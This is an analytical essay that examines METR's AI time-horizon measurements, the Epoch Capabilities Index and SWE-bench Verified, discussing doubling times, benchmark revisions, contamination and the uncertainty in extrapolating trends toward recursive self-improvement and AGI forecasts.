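| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 | 3 to 10 |
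| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of doublings, log₂(*h*₂/*h*₁), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are their horizons. GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 came out 986 days apart. The horizon grew by a factor of 320/3.5, or about 91, which is 6.5 doublings. The doubling time is therefore about 151 days, or five months.

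The result depends on which values and which starting model one uses:

| Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 3.5 minutes | Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 151 days |
| GPT-4, low end of its interval | Opus 4.5, high end | 112 days |
| GPT-4, high end of its interval | Opus 4.5, low end | 213 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 113 days |

The range from 112 to 213 days probably overstates the uncertainty, because either end requires METR to have erred in opposite directions for the two models. Kwa and colleagues found that errors are highly correlated between models, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so they trust the slope more than any single horizon. But their argument is weaker for models as far apart as these two, because GPT-4's horizon depends largely on tasks of a few minutes and Opus 4.5's on tasks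 of several hours.

Over shorter periods, the intervals can hide real differences. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet was released 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The essay accepts that the trend is visible over several years.

### Whether growth sped up in 2024

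A calculation from two models ignores everything in between. METR's published doubling times come from a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons of many models, and they get shorter as the starting date gets later:

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

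The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023. Both lines use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

If growth had been steady, the starting date should have made little difference. Growth appears to have sped up after GPT-4o. In the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon grew by only half a doubling. In the 18 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, it doubled six times, or once every 93 days.

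But GPT-4 may be a misleading place to start. Lee gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 30 seconds, and Epoch AI dates that model to March 2022. By those rough figures, the horizon doubled about every 130 days in the year before GPT-4. The flat stretch that followed could have been a pause after an unusually large jump. A series that begins at GPT-4 would then include the pause without the jump, making the later acceleration look sharper than it would in a longer series.

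A late starting date also magnifies the effect of measurement error. Suppose horizons really double every 150 days, but the evaluator underestimates the first model's horizon by a factor of 1.5 and overestimates the last model's by the same factor. The measured doubling time would be 127 days over the 986 days from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but 91 days over the 273 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

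Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven frontier models, though they did find that o3 lay significantly above the long-run line. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025 models were advancing through the range of one to four hours, which contained only 14 tasks in METR's original data. If an agent passes half of 14 tasks, its score has a margin of error of about ±26 percentage points. The topics of the tasks were also public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

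### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a check

A measure built in a different way can help to decide whether the acceleration was real. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score without using human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that

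score = *σ*(*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)),

where *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*<sub>b</sub> sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new one scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has been tested on the other benchmark. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If *α*<sub>b</sub> is 1 for both benchmarks, the third model is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. The new model is therefore four units more capable than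 the old one.

Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. On the later version of the index, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 129 for GPT-4o, then to 153 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The best score rose by about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and about 16 points a year after that, which is much the same pattern as in METR's series.

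The change is smaller over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which uses models back to December 2021, estimates gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. But the early scores are uncertain. GPT-4's score of 126 had an interval from 115 to 133 in that version of the index.

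Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures to avoid picking a break by eye. The analysts fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the following months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On the index, METR's horizons and a combination of mathematics benchmarks, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did better than a single line. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its size.

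The result also held when Epoch AI used all the main numbered releases instead of only models that set a record, and when it spread the gains evenly over the days between releases to account for developers releasing models more often.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Another possible explanation is that developers have trained their models mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer and the model has more time and tools than WeirdML allows.

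Epoch's index is therefore good evidence that METR's task suite didn't create the acceleration by itself, but weaker evidence about abilities outside coding and mathematics. Developers' training could have raised scores on many checkable benchmarks together, and the two measures would then agree even if other work hadn't seen a similar change. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on coding than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

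### How revisions change the curve

The estimated time horizons of 2023 models changed in January 2026, when METR revised its task suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the grading had errors. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
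| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The revised estimates are lower at the start of the curve and higher at the end, which makes it steeper. They shorten the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 172 days to 151. About four fifths of that change comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, a three-year-old model, and the rest from the higher estimate for Opus 4.5, the newest one.

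METR thinks the new suite is better, but that its tasks probably come from a slightly different population, because METR had no strict rule for choosing them. The confidence intervals account for chance in which tasks METR sampled from a given population, but not for a change in the population.

The second revision, in March 2026, fixed a statistical mistake. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every model's success rate appear to fall too gradually with task length. The penalty lengthened strong models' horizons, because a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task for them, and tended to shorten weak models' horizons. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

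If Opus 4.5 had lost the full 20% and the other horizons had stayed the same, its horizon would be 256 minutes. With an error of this size, the doubling time since GPT-4 would rise only slightly, from 151 to 159 days, but the one since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would rise by about a seventh, from 113 to 130 days.

### The top of the suite

An evaluator needs some tasks that an agent mostly fails to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By early 2026, METR was running out of such tasks. None of its tasks took people more than 30 hours, and only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time. The best models all score nearly the same on a saturated benchmark like MMLU, but METR's estimates spread out when no tasks are hard enough to limit them from above.

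This effect was large for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its corrected 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, and Lee gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours. That estimate apparently predates the correction.

METR tried several other reasonable ways of calculating the same model's horizon:

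| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The adjustment for human times is necessary because the longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be those whose length the evaluator overestimated. METR found that 80% of its experts' estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The true reduction from its adjustment could be anything from nothing to 60%.

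METR also tried crediting Opus 4.6 with passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The standard curve predicts near-perfect success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve and push its 50% point out to longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. An agent's horizon on day-long tasks can therefore depend on how it does on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

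Lee notes that Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If the estimate had been 7 hours 11 minutes, the gain would have been about a fifth. Since excluding the public tasks usually changes a model's horizon by only 5 to 10%, most of the apparent doubling came from a handful of tasks. When METR added a stronger model in May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

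### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was among the most widely quoted benchmarks on which scores rose steeply in this period. It has 500 software repairs from public projects, which OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of expert reviewers. When Kwa and colleagues converted its scores into time horizons, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

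Part of that difference came from errors in the estimated human times. Annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who already knew something about the code, and they underestimated the times for the easiest repairs most. This made the weaker models' time horizons too short and the rise too steep.

Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have serious flaws:

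| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the instructions don't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the instructions don't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One test, for example, looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions. A correct fix failed if it gave the function a different name.

There are about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best model's score. The slowdown may therefore have been due more to the test than to the models.

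OpenAI also found contamination, meaning models had seen test material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, it used a parameter that the hidden tests required, which it had memorized from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task. In one case, Gemini did so from the problem's identification number alone.

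Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the gain of the last six months. Nobody knows how many of them earlier models had already solved, so this doesn't prove that the gain came from memorization. But flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, and readers can't tell from the curve how large either effect is.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation because an audit of SWE-Bench Pro had found many faulty tasks. The earlier rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified still shows progress. OpenAI's audit of that benchmark covered only problems that o3 often failed. Earlier models failed most of the other 362 problems, and current models pass them. The benchmark was more useful for showing that models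 had become much better at repairing software than for measuring how fast they improved.

Contamination seems to matter less for METR's trend. METR counts 34 of its 228 tasks as having both the task and its solution public, and leaving these out made little difference to most models' 50% horizons. The exception was Opus 4.6, which did far better than its predecessor on public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and the model is also strong on similar tasks elsewhere.

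### The model, the harness and spending per task

A longer time horizon could come from a better model, a better harness or more computing power per task. METR tested the effect of the harness by comparing its general-purpose harnesses with those that developers build for their own models. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's simplest harness. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex, and possibly slightly worse. METR was concerned that Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

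Such tests show that the choice between good harnesses made little difference in late 2025. They don't show how GPT-4 would have done with a modern harness. If one had doubled GPT-4's horizon to seven minutes, the growth to Opus 4.5 would be 5.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 179 days instead of 151. A modern harness would have to help GPT-4 far more than that to explain most of the rise.

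METR's series also mixes results from two sets of test software. METR ran the March 2023 GPT-4 on the new tasks with its old software, before the model became unavailable, and ran later models with the new software. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with the old and 164 minutes with the new. Most of the differences between the two sets of software are within the noise, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old one.

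Spending is harder to separate from the model, because a reasoning model is trained to use more tokens before it answers. On Epoch's index in December 2024, the best reasoning model, o1, scored 143 points, and the best non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135. GPT-4 had scored 126. As a rough split, about nine of the 17 points gained since GPT-4 came without reasoning. The other eight or so include the effects of both better training and the extra tokens spent on each answer. Epoch points out that developers introduced these changes within a few months of each other, so the data aren't enough to separate their effects.

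The same applies to METR's chart, which shows what a model can do with an ample budget. A model that needed ten times as many tokens for the same result would have the same time horizon. An employer who wants to know how much cheaper the work became between 2023 and 2025 also needs the cost of each successful run.

### What the period establishes

The increase is large even under several pessimistic assumptions. From the high end of GPT-4's interval to the low end of Opus 4.5's, the horizon grew about 25-fold. Subtracting another 20% for the March correction reduces this to 20-fold. If a modern harness would also have doubled GPT-4's horizon, the growth was about tenfold, or one doubling every ten months. All these errors are unlikely to have occurred together, so actual growth on METR's tasks was probably much faster.

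The evidence fits a doubling time of roughly four to seven months for the whole period. Growth probably sped up during 2024 on coding and mathematics, since METR's horizons and Epoch's index both show it and the reasoning models are a plausible cause. The 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 is much less certain because it depends on a late starting date, a short span and long tasks that mostly have no measured human time, and METR calculated it before the March correction.

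The data are also too imprecise to rank models that are close together. One of the main researchers behind METR's original paper had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little sense in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

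## Extending the trend beyond the data

METR's original paper extended its fitted line past the last data point, to a time horizon of 167 hours, or about a month of one person's work. At one doubling every six to seven months, agents would get there in 2030. Many readers went on from that date to mass unemployment or runaway AI research, which takes three separate steps:

- Extending the score: horizons on METR's kind of task will keep doubling at some rate.
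- Inferring ability on other work: an agent with a month-long horizon can do month-long jobs that nobody has turned into a test.
- Inferring effects: companies will employ fewer people, or AI research will go faster.

Each step can fail even if the ones before it hold. An agent might complete month-long software tasks and still be unable to find out why an accounting firm's clients are leaving. Even if it could, the firm might keep its accountants because clients want a person to sign the accounts.

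### How the 2025 forecast did

A horizon *h*<sub>0</sub> that doubles every *d* months reaches *h*<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>t/d</sup> after *t* months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Thirteen months later METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so the forecast can be compared with a measurement:

| | Horizon after 13 months |
|---|---|
| Forecast, doubling every seven months | 3.6 hours |
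| Forecast, doubling every four months | 9.5 hours |
| Measured for Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The seven-month forecast was too low, and measurement error is unlikely to explain the miss. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its interval, doubling every seven months gives 6.4 hours, below the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval. The four-month forecast falls inside that interval, near the low end. Going from one hour to 16 in thirteen months means a doubling every 3.25 months, but that rate is rough because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used.

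Kwa and colleagues trusted the long-run slope more than the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, but the faster growth proved the better forecast. Nine months after publication, Kwa still regarded the long-run slope and the 2030 date as the paper's most important numbers and thought they had held up well. After Mythos Preview, the 2030 date looks too late. Even if it doubled only every seven months, a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach 167 hours in early 2028.

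Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's trend was weak evidence about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Time horizons have since grown faster than that trend, so it is now weaker evidence against those forecasts.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

By early 2026, the old suite was running out of hard tasks. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher, counts 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

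On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results from an enlarged task suite. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include more open-ended ones, and that METR estimates many would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

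Doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means a tenfold increase a year. January's 89-day doubling time would give 17-fold growth a year, and a seven-month doubling time would give 3.3-fold growth. The new figure also agrees with the older measurements. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, 19 months of doubling every 3.6 months gives 39 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. That is close to the reported "about a working week", but the check is weak because the reported figure is rounded and second-hand, and METR probably fitted its trend to some of the same models.

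Estimated human times are the main weakness of any suite with such long tasks. At $100 an hour, one human attempt at a 167-hour task costs $16,700. If half of all attempts fail, three successful runs of a single task would cost about $100,000. Estimating the time is much cheaper, but experts' estimates for METR's earlier tasks were often wrong by a factor of two or more. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, Astra's 40 hours would be 20. The growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour would then be 4.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 4.4 months. An error of that size would noticeably lengthen the doubling time, but not back to seven months.

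### Curves that agree about the past

All these calculations assume a constant doubling time, which makes the curve exponential. Growth could instead level off towards a ceiling, or each doubling could take less time than the last, which would make growth faster than exponential.

The table compares an example of each kind, all starting from one hour. The exponential doubles every four months. The levelling curve is a logistic that starts at almost the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000 hours. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4.4 months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before.

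| Months | Levelling off | Exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 7.9 hours | 8 hours | 7.3 hours |
| 18 | 22 hours | 23 hours | 22 hours |
| 36 | 340 hours | 510 hours | 1,200 hours |
| 48 | 800 hours | 4,100 hours | 42,000 hours |

After 18 months, the three curves are within 5% of each other. METR's confidence intervals usually extend by a factor of about two in each direction, so nobody could use such measurements to tell the curves apart. By the end of the fourth year, the fastest-growing curve is about fifty times as high as the slowest.

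METR fitted several curves to data on AI models from early 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But a hyperbola is an extreme form of acceleration, so rejecting it does not rule out milder forms. The data also ended before most of the fast growth of 2025. Epoch AI later found in tests that several accelerating curves predicted well.

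METR considers a logistic curve a poor fit because horizon growth shows no sign of slowing. Its other reason is that the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In the example, raising the ceiling from 1,000 hours to 10,000 increases the horizon at 18 months only from 22.1 hours to 22.6. METR is right that the data can't support an estimate of the ceiling, but there may still be one.

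### Compute, checkable tasks and AI researchers

The curves fit the data almost equally well, so a forecaster has to ask what could cause each one. Steady exponential growth is plausible if the inputs to AI development also grow exponentially. Training compute, the computing power that developers use to train a model, has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as a horizon that doubles every seven months. If compute drives the trend, that would explain why the line stayed fairly straight for years, but the similar growth rates don't prove that it does.

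Training compute can't grow 3.5-fold a year forever. If a training run costs $1 billion now, a run six years later would cost about $1.8 trillion at that growth rate and constant prices. Cheaper chips would only delay the problem. If developers stopped increasing their spending so quickly and found no substitute for the extra compute, horizons would probably grow more slowly.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results on checkable tasks, probably caused much of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics. The boost may have been temporary. If reinforcement learning starts with 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while total compute grows 3.5-fold a year, it would take up 29% of the total after one year and all of it after about 16 months. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the total.

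By this argument, the doubling time should eventually return towards seven months, and some observers expected that to begin in 2026. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows little sign of a slowdown, but a trend fitted over several years could hide one in the last few months.

Faster-than-exponential growth would need a cause that strengthens as models improve, and the obvious candidate is AI that helps develop its successors. METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of the company's recent speed-up to AI, but the cause is in dispute. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out greater computing power. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the speed-up. The cause matters for forecasts because growth that depends on spending will slow when the money runs out, while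 growth that comes from research done by AI could sustain itself.

Whether progress accelerates as AI speeds up research depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 20% more research than the last. If better AI also makes researchers 30% faster with each doubling, the next doubling takes 1.2/1.3, or about 92%, as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If AI makes them only 10% faster, the next doubling takes 1.2/1.1, or about 109%, as long, and progress slows down even though AI keeps making researchers faster. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to predict explosive progress.

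There is also a logical argument that the trend will eventually accelerate. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. If such an AI is possible, the doubling time must eventually shrink, though this argument can't be used to predict when.

### Long jobs that divide into short ones

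The curve could also bend upwards because of how METR measures task length, even if AI progress doesn't speed up. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* argues that longer jobs are easier to divide. Debugging one failing test may take an hour, and several people can't share the work because each step depends on the last. A simple browser game takes a day and has separate parts, but changes to one part keep affecting the others. On a month-long project such as an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory page.

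If all large projects could be divided cleanly, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't fully work. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, though, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would.

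A METR researcher proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs instead of the time one person needs. The two have been very similar on METR's tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could diverge on longer ones. For example, a project might take one person 1,000 hours, while a well-organised team could finish it in 150. An agent that could do 150-hour tasks that can't be split up might be close to handling the whole project, so a small improvement could raise its time horizon, measured in hours for one person, from 150 to 1,000.

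If difficulty instead rises steeply beyond the tasks tested so far, as Nguyen and Fithian warn it might, horizons would seem to stall even while the models kept improving at the same rate.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager during a three-year project, or that it could do the whole project alone. None of METR's tasks at the time involved back-and-forth with a person, so the question had no right answer.

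### From 2028 to 2050 on one parameter

Going from 16 hours to a month of work takes 3.4 doublings, and going to a year of work (2,000 hours) takes seven. Even if the doubling time is constant, its value makes a large difference:

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to 167 | From 16 hours to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
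| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

Counting from March 2026, a one-month horizon would arrive between January 2027 and March 2028, and a one-year horizon between late 2027 and spring 2030. The range widens because each doubling adds any error in the doubling time. An error in the starting horizon shifts every date by a fixed amount. If Mythos Preview's horizon was really 8 hours, for example, every date would be one doubling time later.

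Forecasts become far more sensitive to their assumptions when the doubling time can change. The forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Kwa warns that changing this one parameter can move the forecast arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value. One of the model's developers replied that a constant doubling time gave 2035 with his other settings. He put little weight on that date because other inputs, such as the horizon an Automated Coder would need, were also matters of judgement.

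A simple calculation shows why data can't settle the question soon. It assumes a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and a next doubling that takes 3.6 months. The horizon reaches 160 hours after two doublings and about 20,000 hours, or ten years of work, after nine.

| Each later doubling takes | Time to 160 hours | Time to ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 6.8 months | 22 months |
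| The same time | 7.2 months | 32 months |
| 10% more | 7.6 months | 49 months |
| 20% more | 7.9 months | 75 months |

The four cases reach 160 hours within about a month of each other, in spring 2027, but they reach ten-year horizons at different times between 2028 and 2032. METR would have to date the 160-hour point to within a couple of weeks to tell the cases apart. Any precise date for the ten-year horizon therefore depends mostly on an assumption about how the doubling time will change.

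### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

*Revisiting a prediction ten months early* revisits a forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecast allowed for recent acceleration and put the median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, the paper raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

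By November METR's figure was about a working week, so the January median forecast was too low. The revised forecast may be slightly too high, since 40 hours in September would become about 85 by the end of December at a 3.6-month doubling. Another strong model could still raise the figure enough to match the forecast.

A forecast of time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning was much too slow. The forecasters used data from 2019 to April 2026 and expected the horizon to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of Astra on the same tasks, five months after the forecast's last data point. Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, although anything from eight minutes to an hour was possible because the model had nearly saturated the suite. Even eight minutes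 would be ahead of the forecast, and the likely range is roughly what the forecasters had expected for 2030.

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, erred in the other direction on task length. According to Naam, it projected that AI would complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. Two months of work is about eight times METR's working week, or three doublings. At the current rate, the scenario was almost a year too fast.

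The same scenario may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. METR found that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, and Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this came several months earlier than the scenario predicted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with decreasing human help.) Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR is right, AI can accelerate research substantially before it can do months-long tasks, and the scenario linked the two too closely.

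*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, returned to his original date after METR's study. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The magazine adds that most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be a few years away. Zvi's shorter estimate of less than a year until full recursive self-improvement is explicitly a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI speeds up research at least as fast as research gets harder.

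Expert surveys have also shifted considerably. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, describe a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A survey one year earlier had put the date at 2060. Since the median moved 13 years between the two surveys, neither date should be treated as accurate to within a decade. Sarma and colleagues also point out that hardly any AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody knows whose long-range forecasts are reliable. The cases above cover only months or a year or two, and accuracy over that range doesn't show that a forecaster can predict events ten years ahead.

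### From horizons to other work, research and jobs

Progress on one kind of test has often been a poor guide to when another would start to improve quickly. Second Thoughts gives the example of someone studying the rise in speech recognition scores in 2013. They might have predicted the scores of 2015, but not that reading comprehension would start to improve quickly after 2016. METR's time horizon is similarly limited as a guide to when agents will improve at work that depends on judgement, where they have lagged.

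Estimating the effect on research speed requires different data. If agents take over a share *f* of researchers' working time without adding any work, and people do the rest as before, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Taking over 80% of the work would make it five times as fast. But people still have to write requests and check results. If this takes a quarter of the time that agents save, the remaining human work is 20% + 20% = 40%, and research is only 2.5 times as fast. Neither *f* nor the time spent on requests and checking can be derived from a time horizon, and waiting for experiments to run could reduce the gain further.

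OpenAI has begun to publish evidence of this more direct kind. It reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep their agents for three months. If output were proportional to staff, this would mean that the remaining 60% with agents produce at least as much as the full team without them, so agents multiply each person's output by at least about 1.7. But the question was hypothetical, and losing 40% of a team may reduce its output by less than 40%. Usage is even weaker evidence, since people can spend more on agents without getting more done.

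Even perfect knowledge of what AI can do would leave much about the future of jobs uncertain. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers forecast that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that labour would not be fully automated until 2116, since that also depends on companies adopting the machines. Sarma and colleagues warn that changes in wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, which is far less than the 69 years between these two forecasts. Both years may be badly wrong, but the survey shows that AI researchers did not expect labour to be fully automated as soon as machines could do every task.

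Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He is close to right about jobs, because the chart contains no information about hiring, regulation or customers. But his conclusion goes too far as a criticism of forecasts about software benchmarks, because METR's series was useful for anticipating how quickly those scores would rise.

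### The case for extrapolating anyway

Forecasters who reject trend lines could instead extrapolate AI companies' revenue, or argue from first principles about whether current methods can reach AGI, but their final date would still depend heavily on intuition. The usual argument for simple trends is that they have often beaten expert judgement. They also leave less room for wishful thinking, and anyone can check them later.

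Opus 4.5 had a METR time horizon of just over five hours in November 2025. Doubling that every four months gives about 26 hours in September 2026, less than one doubling short of Astra's horizon of a working week. Doubling it every seven months gives about 13 hours, so the forecast depends on which rate the forecaster chooses. Extrapolating a trend replaces many judgements with one judgement about which period to fit, and that judgement accounted for much of the error in 2025.

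The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* cites Moore's law as an exponential trend that held for more than 50 years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years, which reduces growth over a decade from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. So even in this famous case of successful extrapolation, growth remained exponential but was slower than first predicted. Moore's law is also famous because it lasted, and people seldom remember the trends that soon broke.

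People's reactions to a trend can also affect it. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, partly in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising. That spending helps make the forecast come true, but disappointed investors, a new law or a developer's decision to stop could end the trend. None of these would be visible in the earlier data points.

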